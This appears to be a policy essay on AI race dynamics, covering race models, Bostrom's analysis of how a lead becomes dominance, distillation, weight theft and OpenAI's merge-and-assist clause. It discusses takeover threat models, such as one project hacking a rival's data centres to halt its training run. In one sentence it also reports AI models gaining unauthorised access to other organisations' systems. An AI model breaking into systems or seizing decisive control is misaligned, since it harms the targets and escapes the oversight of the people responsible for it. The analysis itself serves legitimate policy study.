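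The third simplification is that precautions slow development and that speed is harmful only because it means taking fewer of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a faster race also leaves less time at each level of capability to use the AI of the day in safety research. Hurrying would then make A's AI more dangerous even if A skipped none of its planned tests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would make it harder for them to cooperate on safety research. But precautions sometimes speed up development, because a model that ignores instructions is of little use to the people building its successor. I think the added danger from hurrying is likely to outweigh this benefit near the end of a close race, when nobody has time to make use of a more reliable model.

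### When second place means the end

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled a race between two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. The first to deploy gets nearly everything, and the other loses its sovereignty. Tan concluded that in such a race the size of the possible disaster has no effect on when a state deploys.

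Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *p* the probability that it is safe, *K* the cost of a disaster to each side, and *S* the follower's share of the value. The two payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*K* − *I*

Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*K*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*), whatever *K* is. With *I* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and the follower getting nothing, a state deploys once AGI is worth more than 2. For the leader to break even, AGI would have to be worth 102 if the loss from a disaster were 100, or 1,002 if the loss were 1,000, but the deployment threshold stays at 2 in both cases. Tan calls the range between the deployment threshold and the break-even value the "suicide region".

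Giving the follower a share of the value closes the gap only if the share is large. With a disaster cost of 100, the suicide region disappears only when the follower gets about 49.5 percent. In the 2013 model, by contrast, even a modest consolation prize improves safety considerably.

The two models differ so much because they make different assumptions about how going first affects the risk. In the 2013 model, B can overtake A only by being less careful, so its victory makes disaster more likely, and B takes that into account. In Tan's comparison, the chance of disaster is the same whichever state deploys. That assumption is reasonable for the last moments of a race between equals, if each is certain that the other is about to deploy, but it is a poor fit for the months before, when one side's delay might lead the other to delay too, and both could use the time to make their systems safer.

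Models of that earlier period allow for more restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose in advance whether to accelerate, where the one that comes second still gets some benefit. In this model, cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first.

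The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates where the thresholds lie. In its model, a state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a disaster −*C*. Rescaled to the units of the 2013 model, these payoffs give an enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*). When the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the enmities of 1, 0.25 and 0.1 in the first table correspond to *C* = 0, 3 and 9.

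For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas make pausing the better choice when *C* is above about 1.6 if the other state pauses, and above about 8.9 if it races. Between those values, both a joint pause and a joint race are stable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states face this kind of trust dilemma. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a better outcome for the loser helps here too, though much less than in the 2013 table.

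Roussel and colleagues also found cases in which the leader pauses while the trailing competitor keeps racing, hoping to overtake. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they assume that the race stops when somebody wins, but they acknowledge that the loser of a real race might continue.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, removed the finish line, so neither of the two firms ever wins outright, and one that falls behind can catch up. Each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

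Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Selfish firms can therefore restrain themselves without government intervention, but only if they fear disaster enough and neither can turn a temporary lead into permanent control.

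To maintain a mutual pause, rival firms also need to see what each other is doing. If a firm can hide its newest system before release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the pause more tempting. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's capability was dangerous because the teams had only one decision to make. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same knowledge to check that a rival is still holding back.

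## How long a lead must be to become dominance, 2014 to 2026

In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, two firms can restrain themselves only if neither can turn a temporary lead into permanent control. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tried to work out when a lead can become permanent control by comparing the usual time between rival projects with how long a takeoff lasts. If project A finishes its takeoff before project B's begins, B's training run will produce a model that A surpassed long ago.

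### Bostrom's comparison of lags and takeoffs

*Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online group that read Bostrom's book in 2014, defines his three speeds of takeoff. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes days, or weeks at most. Bostrom thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and highly likely that several would go through a slow one together. He thought either outcome was possible in a moderate takeoff.

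To estimate the usual lag, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military or symbolic reasons:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
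| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The 36-month gap for the fusion bomb is measured to a more advanced Soviet test in 1955. Three of the six gaps are four months or less and the other three are three years or more, so there isn't really a typical gap. All six are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

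These races are an imperfect guide to AI. Each involved the same two countries and required new hardware. The laggard often had spies, and the leader's success showed that the technology was possible. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison. By the early 1970s, cryptographers at a British intelligence agency knew two basic ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, unaware that anyone was ahead of them. A laboratory with an unreleased model could have a similar hidden lead.

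A lead shorter than the takeoff may still be enough for dominance, because a takeoff can speed up as it goes on. Bostrom imagined a year-long takeoff in which project A is six months ahead of project B. People do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, until the *crossover*, when the AI starts doing most of it. Superintelligence follows three months later. When A reaches superintelligence, B is still three months short of its own crossover. Bostrom thought A could then disable B and make its own control permanent.

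Bostrom's formula for the speed of a takeoff divides the effort put into improving an AI by the difficulty of improving it. After the crossover, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. In one illustration, improvement also gets easier as the AI gets better. An AI that had been doubling in capability every 18 months then doubles in the first 7.5 months after the crossover, and is a thousand times as capable after just under 18 months. By the same formula, if B reached the crossover one month after A, A would be about 40 times as capable as B by then. Bostrom didn't offer this as a forecast, and physical limits would stop such growth at some point.

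A is less likely to pull away before the crossover. Katja Grace pointed out in the reading group guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that most of A's improvement then comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving about as fast.

Even a long lead only gives its holder an opportunity to stop rivals. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months and didn't use the time to stop the Soviet project. Members of Grace's group disagreed about whether it could have. One argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it.

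### A four-month lead, worked through

Suppose developers A and B both double their AI's capability every four months, and A is four months ahead. A's AI is then twice as capable as B's. Now A's AI takes over the research, and its capability starts to double every month. B's AI keeps its old pace until it reaches the same point four months later. By then A's AI has doubled four more times, so it is 16 times as capable as B's. After that both double monthly and the gap stays at 16-fold, though A is still only four months ahead, as it was at the start.

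With a two-week lead, the same acceleration would leave A only 1.4 times as capable as B. When two developers grow at the same pace, the ratio of their capabilities is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. A one-month lead therefore makes the leader 19 percent more capable when doubling takes four months, and 100 percent more capable when it takes one. This matters for safety well before anyone automates research, because if B spends an extra month on tests just before the acceleration, it will be half as capable afterwards as it would have been at the same date without them.

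Suppose B steals A's weights two months after A automates its research, when B is halfway to automating its own. B immediately has an AI as good as A's. It can match A's pace if it has enough chips to run the stolen model as widely as A does, but with too few, it may double only every two months.

| Months since A automated research | Gap without theft | Gap with theft, B then matches A's pace | Gap with theft, B then doubles every two months |
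|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 5.7-fold | none | none |
| 4 | 16-fold | none | 2-fold |
| 10 | 16-fold | none | 16-fold |

One theft permanently eliminates A's lead if B has enough chips. If B is short of chips, the theft helps only temporarily, and by month ten B is as far behind as a B that stole nothing but could match A's pace once it had automated its own research.

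The thief also has to get the stolen model working. Bostrom thought that a rival could watch the leader closely and still need many months to switch to the leader's approach. A member of Grace's reading group objected that anyone who had the leader's code could just run it. Another answered that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose. If B took a month to get the model working, A would have doubled its capability again by then.

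The example leaves out what A and B legally learn from each other and treats capability as a single number. Nobody has a scale on which a 16-fold lead has a known military or commercial meaning. A might be 16 times as good at designing experiments but no better at getting chips delivered.

### Dominance without a sudden takeoff

Grace's guide includes a reply to Bostrom's chapter by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Like Hanson, he expected new technologies to spread, at least within one country or alliance. He argued that a small group with better technology still does less research than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the group's size. The group will usually sell or license its technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. In a war, alliances share technology until there are at most a handful of competing sides.

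Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a developer that spent 100 billion dollars would need only a 100-fold increase. The growth in AI budgets has therefore weakened his objection since 2014.

A member of the reading group replied that a project needn't outproduce the whole world if it can overpower the part that matters, such as the major armies. Christiano doubted that AI would be better suited to war than to production. He expected governments to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets rather than let it start seizing theirs. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might suddenly have 90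 percent. The change would have to be fast and surprise almost everyone, which is harder to imagine now that so many investors and governments are watching.

Grace added that AI can become far more capable than the rest of humanity without making its developer dominant. If A sells copies of its AI to thousands of organisations, possibly including B, each copy works for its buyer.

Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argued that an AI might need only a small edge in one crucial offensive ability, rather than vast superiority over people at everything. A defender has to stop every attack, and attackers tend to benefit from new technology first. But the attacker also has to survive its own attack. An AI that depends on power stations run by people would endanger itself by wrecking the economy that runs them. A company that buys its chips from the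 same suppliers as everyone else faces a similar limit.

Sotala was writing about taking over the world, which takes much more capability than stopping B's run. To stop the run, A has to get past the defences of B's data centres, and it might manage that with a modest lead in hacking and no particular advantage in anything else. His argument therefore makes it more likely that A could end B's run long before A had a decisive strategic advantage.

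In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more. He believed that several times in the past 300 years, the leading country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. For instance, a new type of warship could sometimes defeat whole fleets of the old type. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of 3 years should be enough at 10 times the speed, and 0.3 years at 100 times.

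No country ever got thirty years ahead. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out anyway. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak far less than a national economy, since faster research wouldn't make spies 10 to 100 times better. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. In his scenario, the leading AI companies go quiet and live off investors or government money. They keep their own ideas secret while using everyone else's published ones. The leader's advantage narrows from a year to six months, which he thought could still be enough. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at the speeds he had assumed they would equal only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below thirty.

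Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his argument: he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year and A is three years ahead, with 300 ideas that B lacks. If everyone speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, B can find 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, A would need 3,000 ideas that B lacks. It can't maintain that lead if it finds only a tenth of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public sources that B can read too.

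One reader asked whether dominance might depend on the number of ideas A holds rather than the time they represent, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. Either way, speeding up the whole world doesn't by itself make an ordinary lead decisive. A's 300 ideas are still worth only three years of progress at the old pace. In the four-month example, A got so far ahead because it sped up alone and B learned nothing from it. Kokotajlo still thought a single company could probably reach a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

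Yudkowsky had already linked a runaway lead to how much of a project's progress comes from its own work. Christiano's view fits a leader that depends on everyone else's discoveries, while Bostrom's fits a leader whose AI makes most of the discoveries itself.

### How far apart developers are now

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage from an essay he published in November. Amodei runs one of the leading companies, so he can see how close its American rivals are, but he also campaigns for policies that would keep China behind.

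Epoch AI's estimate for China is close to his. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, measured by public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds about two months to the American lead, though nobody outside the laboratories can check that adjustment.

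Open-weight models limit how far developers in other countries can fall behind. B can abandon its own training run and, if it has the chips, use the best open-weight model, which would leave it six or seven months behind in the cyber capabilities that Epoch measured. This limit lasts only as long as some developer near the frontier keeps releasing its weights.

Amodei's figures look reassuring if takeoff is slow, but if it is moderate, they are about as long as the six-month lead that was enough for dominance in Bostrom's example. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could then slow down. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian suspects that the size of the lead Americans want depends more on fear of losing than on any measured gap.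 Evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people kept describing China as catching up.

### What lengthens a lead and what shortens it

Chips explain a large part of the American lead over China. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting the chips Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The think tank expects this advantage to give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power.

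Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of chips adds a little over three months to a lead. A government that cut B's supply of chips in half would therefore set B back by only about three months at today's pace. If A were doubling its capability monthly, the same three months would be an 8-fold gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a 10-fold chip advantage with one to two years, compared with about 11 months on the Institute for Progress's figures.

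Once an AI can do research, chips become even more valuable, because a developer can use them to run more AI researchers. Bostrom noted that a project could then rent more computers from cloud companies without waiting for anyone to build them. If only one project had such an AI, it might also pay less for the computers, since nobody else could make such good use of them. New chip factories would take years to build, unless superintelligence sped up construction.

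Distillation is the best-documented way to close a gap. B sends A's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which gives B some of A's abilities without repeating A's research. The Institute for Progress estimates that distilling American models without permission has shortened China's lag by about 6.5 months, from the 13 months it would otherwise be. It based this estimate partly on experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that such evidence is scarce.

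These figures are good enough to show that copying matters a great deal, but not to establish how far behind China would be without it. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives a gap close to the seven months that Epoch observed. But the ChinaTalk article argues that distillation and several other benefits of following are together worth more than 6.5 months to Chinese laboratories, and it puts the true gap at about nine months. If both claims are right, China would be more than 15 months behind on its own, whereas the estimate from chips is 13.

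Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese developers had sent its models about 16 million exchanges for distillation. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million and concentrated on coding tasks that the model works through by itself over many steps. In September an Alibaba campaign reached 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes similar accusations from American officials and security agencies. American developers stand to gain if Washington punishes the competitors they accuse, but distillation is easy enough that it would be surprising if nobody did it.

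The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to defend themselves by hiding their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part to train on, and using software to detect people who try to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent. Neither figure measures how much this will slow B. Resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

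Hiding the reasoning also protects coding skill less than mathematical skill. When A's model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see every action. B can collect those actions, keep the ones that produced working code, and train on them. AI research is mostly software work, so B can most easily copy the skill that would let it automate its own research. In the four-month example, that would bring B to the turning point sooner.

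Followers also have less dramatic ways to save time and money. American laboratories pay high prices for new training data and for tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. A few months later, the sellers often offer the same material to more buyers at much lower prices. Promising methods spread as researchers write papers and blog posts, talk at parties and change jobs. Chinese developers also get American chips through smugglers, or rent them in data centres in Southeast Asia. Theft of model weights is rarer, as far as anyone knows, but one successful theft could help a follower more than all these other methods combined.

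ChinaTalk compares a follower to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another. Bostrom used the same comparison in 2014 and added that the cyclist loses this shelter by falling too far back. Once the leader has moved on to a different kind of system, the follower may be unable to use the leader's latest discoveries even if it hears about them. All these ways of catching up should therefore work best when the gap is small. A rival that has stayed within seven months of the leader by following closely may fall behind quickly once it loses that advantage.

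A can also deprive B of that protection by withholding its models. ChinaTalk estimates that if American laboratories held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. In the four-month example, a developer with that policy could go from a 2-fold to a 16-fold gap before anyone outside saw the model responsible. It would lose sales in the meantime. Kokotajlo thought this was affordable in 2019, when AI companies regularly went years without a profit. Today's projects cost far more and their lenders expect repayment, so withholding models would be harder for a company than for a state.

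Automated research would also make secrets easier to keep. As long as people do A's research, B can hire some of them, but Bostrom observed that an AI system has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. Much of what keeps today's leads short could disappear just as the leader speeds up.

### Whether slightly older AI can defend itself

By the time A has a superintelligence, B will have something almost as advanced, and so will the governments and companies that A would have to overcome. Christiano made this point in the discussion below Grace's guide. He wrote that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the present world, because the world is completely unprepared, but that he would be surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked close.

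*Against racing to AGI* also doubts that the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely. If the winner can't, other nations can resist it, at least jointly, and may catch up in time. Losing would then be much less frightening, which would reduce hostility.

A follower may also have strengths that don't show up in comparisons of models. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting AI that is a year or two behind but putting it to work sooner in factories, robots and drones. An American model that was two years ahead but mostly answered questions in a data centre might not be much use against those. Astral Codex Ten notes that the strategy makes sense only for planners who don't expect AI to improve itself rapidly, since a lead of a year or two could be decisive in an intelligence explosion.

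How well B's older AI can protect B depends on both the size of the gap and the balance between attack and defence. With a 1.4-fold gap, B could probably use its model to find most of the weaknesses in its data centre that A's model could find, and repair them first. That assumption would be much less safe with a 16-fold gap, and if Sotala is right that one missed weakness is enough for an attack to succeed, even a 1.4-fold gap might be dangerous. Whether any gap in AI would let its holder defeat a state with nuclear weapons is a separate question.

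### Leads that reinforce themselves

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) tries to distinguish leads that fade from leads that grow. Sytsma models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have and, in some versions of the model, how much capital they have. The leader has a *decisive economic advantage* when these gaps reinforce one another, making it increasingly hard for the follower to compete.

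An intelligence explosion would be enough to create a decisive economic advantage, but two other processes could also create one. Wide use may produce data and experience that improve the AI and so attract more use, and profits from AI may pay for data centres that earn further profits.

But technology spreads to the follower, and the leader needs time to build new capacity. Whether the lead grows depends largely on whether these effects are stronger than the feedback that widens it. In a simplified model with only one gap, the same initial lead can shrink or grow. If feedback widens the gap by 30 percent a year and imitation narrows it by 50 percent, it shrinks by a fifth each year and is about a tenth of its original size after ten years. If imitation narrows it by only 10 percent a year, it grows by a fifth each year and is about six times its original size after ten years.

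Sytsma ran the full model thousands of times with widely varying assumptions. Some leads faded, and some modest ones grew into extreme dominance. Self-reinforcing leads are therefore possible under many assumptions, but the runs don't show how likely they are, because nobody knows which assumptions are right. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, works reliably and stays under its owners' control. It covers whole economies, so it applies more directly to the United States and China than to two laboratories. A country can also be economically dominant without being able to conquer other countries.

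Under this model, feedback deserves closer attention than the size of the lead. For AI research, the question is whether progress keeps getting faster. An AI that writes code for its developers could double their pace just once, so that successive doublings of capability might take two months each instead of four. In a compounding process, they would take four months, then two, then one. Reports that AI does a growing share of a laboratory's work fit both patterns. In November, Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without people. He evidently thought it was close enough to need a law and that there was still time to pass one.

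A single jump in speed could still be enough for dominance. The 16-fold gap in the four-month example came from one acceleration, after which both developers grew at a constant rate. B would fall further behind if growth kept accelerating. If A's first doubling after automation took a month and each later one took half as long as the one before, A would reach physical limits within two months, while B, still four months behind, would not yet have begun to accelerate.

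In Sytsma's results, too, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to halt the leader later. It can delay or avoid dominance that comes from wide use and reinvested profits, but it can generally do little once an intelligence explosion is under way. A follower that believes this has good reason to hurry at the expense of safety. It also has good reason to make a deal early, because its staff, chips and half-trained model are worth most to the leader while the leader could still lose.

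## Joining the leader: merger promises, buyouts and lost funding since 2018

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to make an early deal of this kind because it feared a late race to AGI with no time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This commitment is called the *merge-and-assist clause*, although OpenAI promised only to help and didn't mention a merger.

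OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It did not say who would estimate that chance or judge the other project's values, so in practice OpenAI decides whether the clause applies.

Suppose developer A has a 60 percent chance of reaching AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 55 percent chance. Both meet the suggested trigger, so OpenAI can plausibly deny that A is close "before we do". Its staff can also point to unreleased models that outsiders can't examine. The clause is therefore easiest to escape in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in the 2013 race model. OpenAI could give up more easily if it were hopelessly behind, but its promise would then do little for safety.

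OpenAI also asked for nothing in return for its help. The leading project wouldn't have to share profits or control, or even accept the offer. If every laboratory made the same promise, each would have a reason to announce that it was close to building AGI and wait for the others to stop competing.

### Whether the promise still stands

The clause once had some legal support. OpenAI's old operating agreement, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain quotes, put the company's mission and the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome.

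In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Its original proposal hadn't mentioned the Charter, but the Attorneys General of California and Delaware insisted on it. OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025) that the new company would publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. Delaware went further and made the use of those principles a condition of its consent (Delaware News, 2025).

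Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a renewed commitment that doesn't legally bind the company, because the clause isn't in its certificate of incorporation. California could presumably go to court if OpenAI took the Charter down, but it would have a much harder case if OpenAI left it on its website and declined to help anybody.

Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles* in April and left out the Charter's promise to stop and assist. He did expect periods when OpenAI would need to work with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before proceeding further, but pausing for joint work concedes much less than leaving the race. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but Altman's text neither repeats nor withdraws the promise, and OpenAI's website still carried the full Charter afterwards.

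It is unclear which document counts for more inside the company. In a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the five newer principles as its guide. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm the clause in its first annual report on its mission and to describe how it is preparing to carry it out. A month later, Altman reportedly told employees that OpenAI couldn't risk losing ground to competitors (The News International, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*). The promise is still in writing, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

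### What joining the leader would take

Suppose OpenAI decided that A had met the trigger, and A wanted OpenAI's help. OpenAI would first have to stop its own training run. Competition law mostly deals with agreements between rivals, so OpenAI has more freedom to stop on its own than to stop as part of a deal, such as the agreements it foresaw in the Charter.

InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers have warned that coordination between large laboratories could count as restricting output, and so break American competition rules. Amodei wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought his company's safety talks with Anthropic and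 Google DeepMind needed no exemption. But those talks seem to have been about cooperating on safety, not a broader agreement to slow or halt development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

In 2026, two American senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. Letting one company close its training run and hand its chips to another would go much further. Even the modest requests met resistance. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said they looked like an attempt to keep newcomers out of the market, according to Delo.ua's *OpenAI об'єднує зусилля з Google та Anthropic для контролю за безпекою ШІ*. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, made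 a similar complaint. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a merger would leave customers with one fewer supplier, whatever its motive.

A could take over OpenAI's data centres, but it would also take on the bills. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) describes OpenAI's Stargate programme as an effort to secure 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, with an associated investment of $500 billion. Ten gigawatts is enough to power more than five million chips. OpenAI's engineers could refuse to move to A. If A were Anthropic, many of them would be joining people who had left OpenAI because they disagreed with it about how to build AI safely.

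A leader that shared its weights and methods with OpenAI would want to know whether Microsoft could use them too. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft came out of OpenAI's restructuring with 27 percent of the company and access to its technology through 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel has verified. Microsoft's earlier rights had excluded AGI.

The sharing that laboratories have actually discussed is far more limited. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes negotiations that September over letting OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's commercial models. Each company would send questions to the other's models through a software interface, without receiving their weights, and would keep none of the data.

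Control and profit may be the hardest things to divide. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They can therefore disregard what giving up the race costs investors if it counts as a safety decision, but not if it counts as a business decision. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how it distinguishes the two. Investors who object can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

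The nonprofit that controls OpenAI would have to approve a sale of the company, and must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. Three weeks is very little time to review a merger of this size, but a leader whose capability doubled every month would improve by about 60 percent in that time. The nonprofit also owns 26 percent of the company and will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this bonus could reward speed when caution would serve the public better. The bonus also gives the nonprofit a reason to oppose merging with the leader early.

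OpenAI and A would also need to agree on what each was worth. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed on how to count revenue, according to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026). OpenAI accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue by recording the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI recorded only the net amount. Anthropic replied that it followed normal accounting rules.

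Even if they agreed on a price, OpenAI could argue that A wasn't safety-conscious enough to deserve help. During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI could cite Anthropic's break-ins as a reason to refuse, and Anthropic could reply that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was worse. Each company can point to many failings in the other and has a strong financial reason to believe the criticism.

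### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

The closest real case came when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Within days, Reuters reported, citing two sources, that the board had asked Amodei to replace him and had raised merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined both, according to 新智元. He had been OpenAI's vice-president of research until late 2020, when he left with a group of colleagues, and founded Anthropic in 2021.

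The merger failed because Amodei said no, and the report of the approach doesn't explain his reasons. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back in charge within days. If the board had signed a merger agreement that week, the merged company could have ended up with almost none of OpenAI's staff.

The Charter's clause didn't apply here, because it has a trailing company help the one in front, and the board was offering to put the leading company under the head of a smaller rival. OpenAI had the best-known AI product in the world, and nobody had shown that Anthropic was about to build AGI. The episode is better evidence of how much power staff have over a merger than of what OpenAI would do if it were losing. The merger might still have had large effects. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by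 suggesting that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

Altman raised a much bigger merger in October 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that, at a meeting with employees, he went through several proposals for developing AI safely. Under one, which he called the "Demis plan" after Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the main laboratories would merge or do their research through a single body, which would supply its models to participating countries. Hassabis had suggested an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, about ten years earlier, but has more recently promoted an industry body that would set standards and leave the companies separate.

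If all the main laboratories merged, none would have to worry that another would overtake it while it ran more tests. One organisation would also decide when to release the strongest models and which countries could have them. Altman reportedly preferred international inspections, and Infobae reports that OpenAI planned to choose which approach to promote within a year. Meta and Nvidia already object that the proposed standards body would shield the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors, and they would have much stronger grounds to object to a full merger.

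### Promising the winnings in advance

Companies that can't agree to merge might still agree to share their profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel et al., 2020) proposes that AI firms promise, before anyone knows which of them will win, to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach a substantial share of the world's economic output.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, and a firm promises to give away half of any annual profit above 1 percent of that, or $1.2 trillion. If the firm earns $3 trillion, it gives away $900 billion and keeps $2.1 trillion. If it earns $100 billion, it gives away nothing. A firm that sees a 1 percent chance of earning the $3 trillion is giving up an expected $9 billion a year. It might accept that in exchange for public goodwill and the same promise from its rivals.

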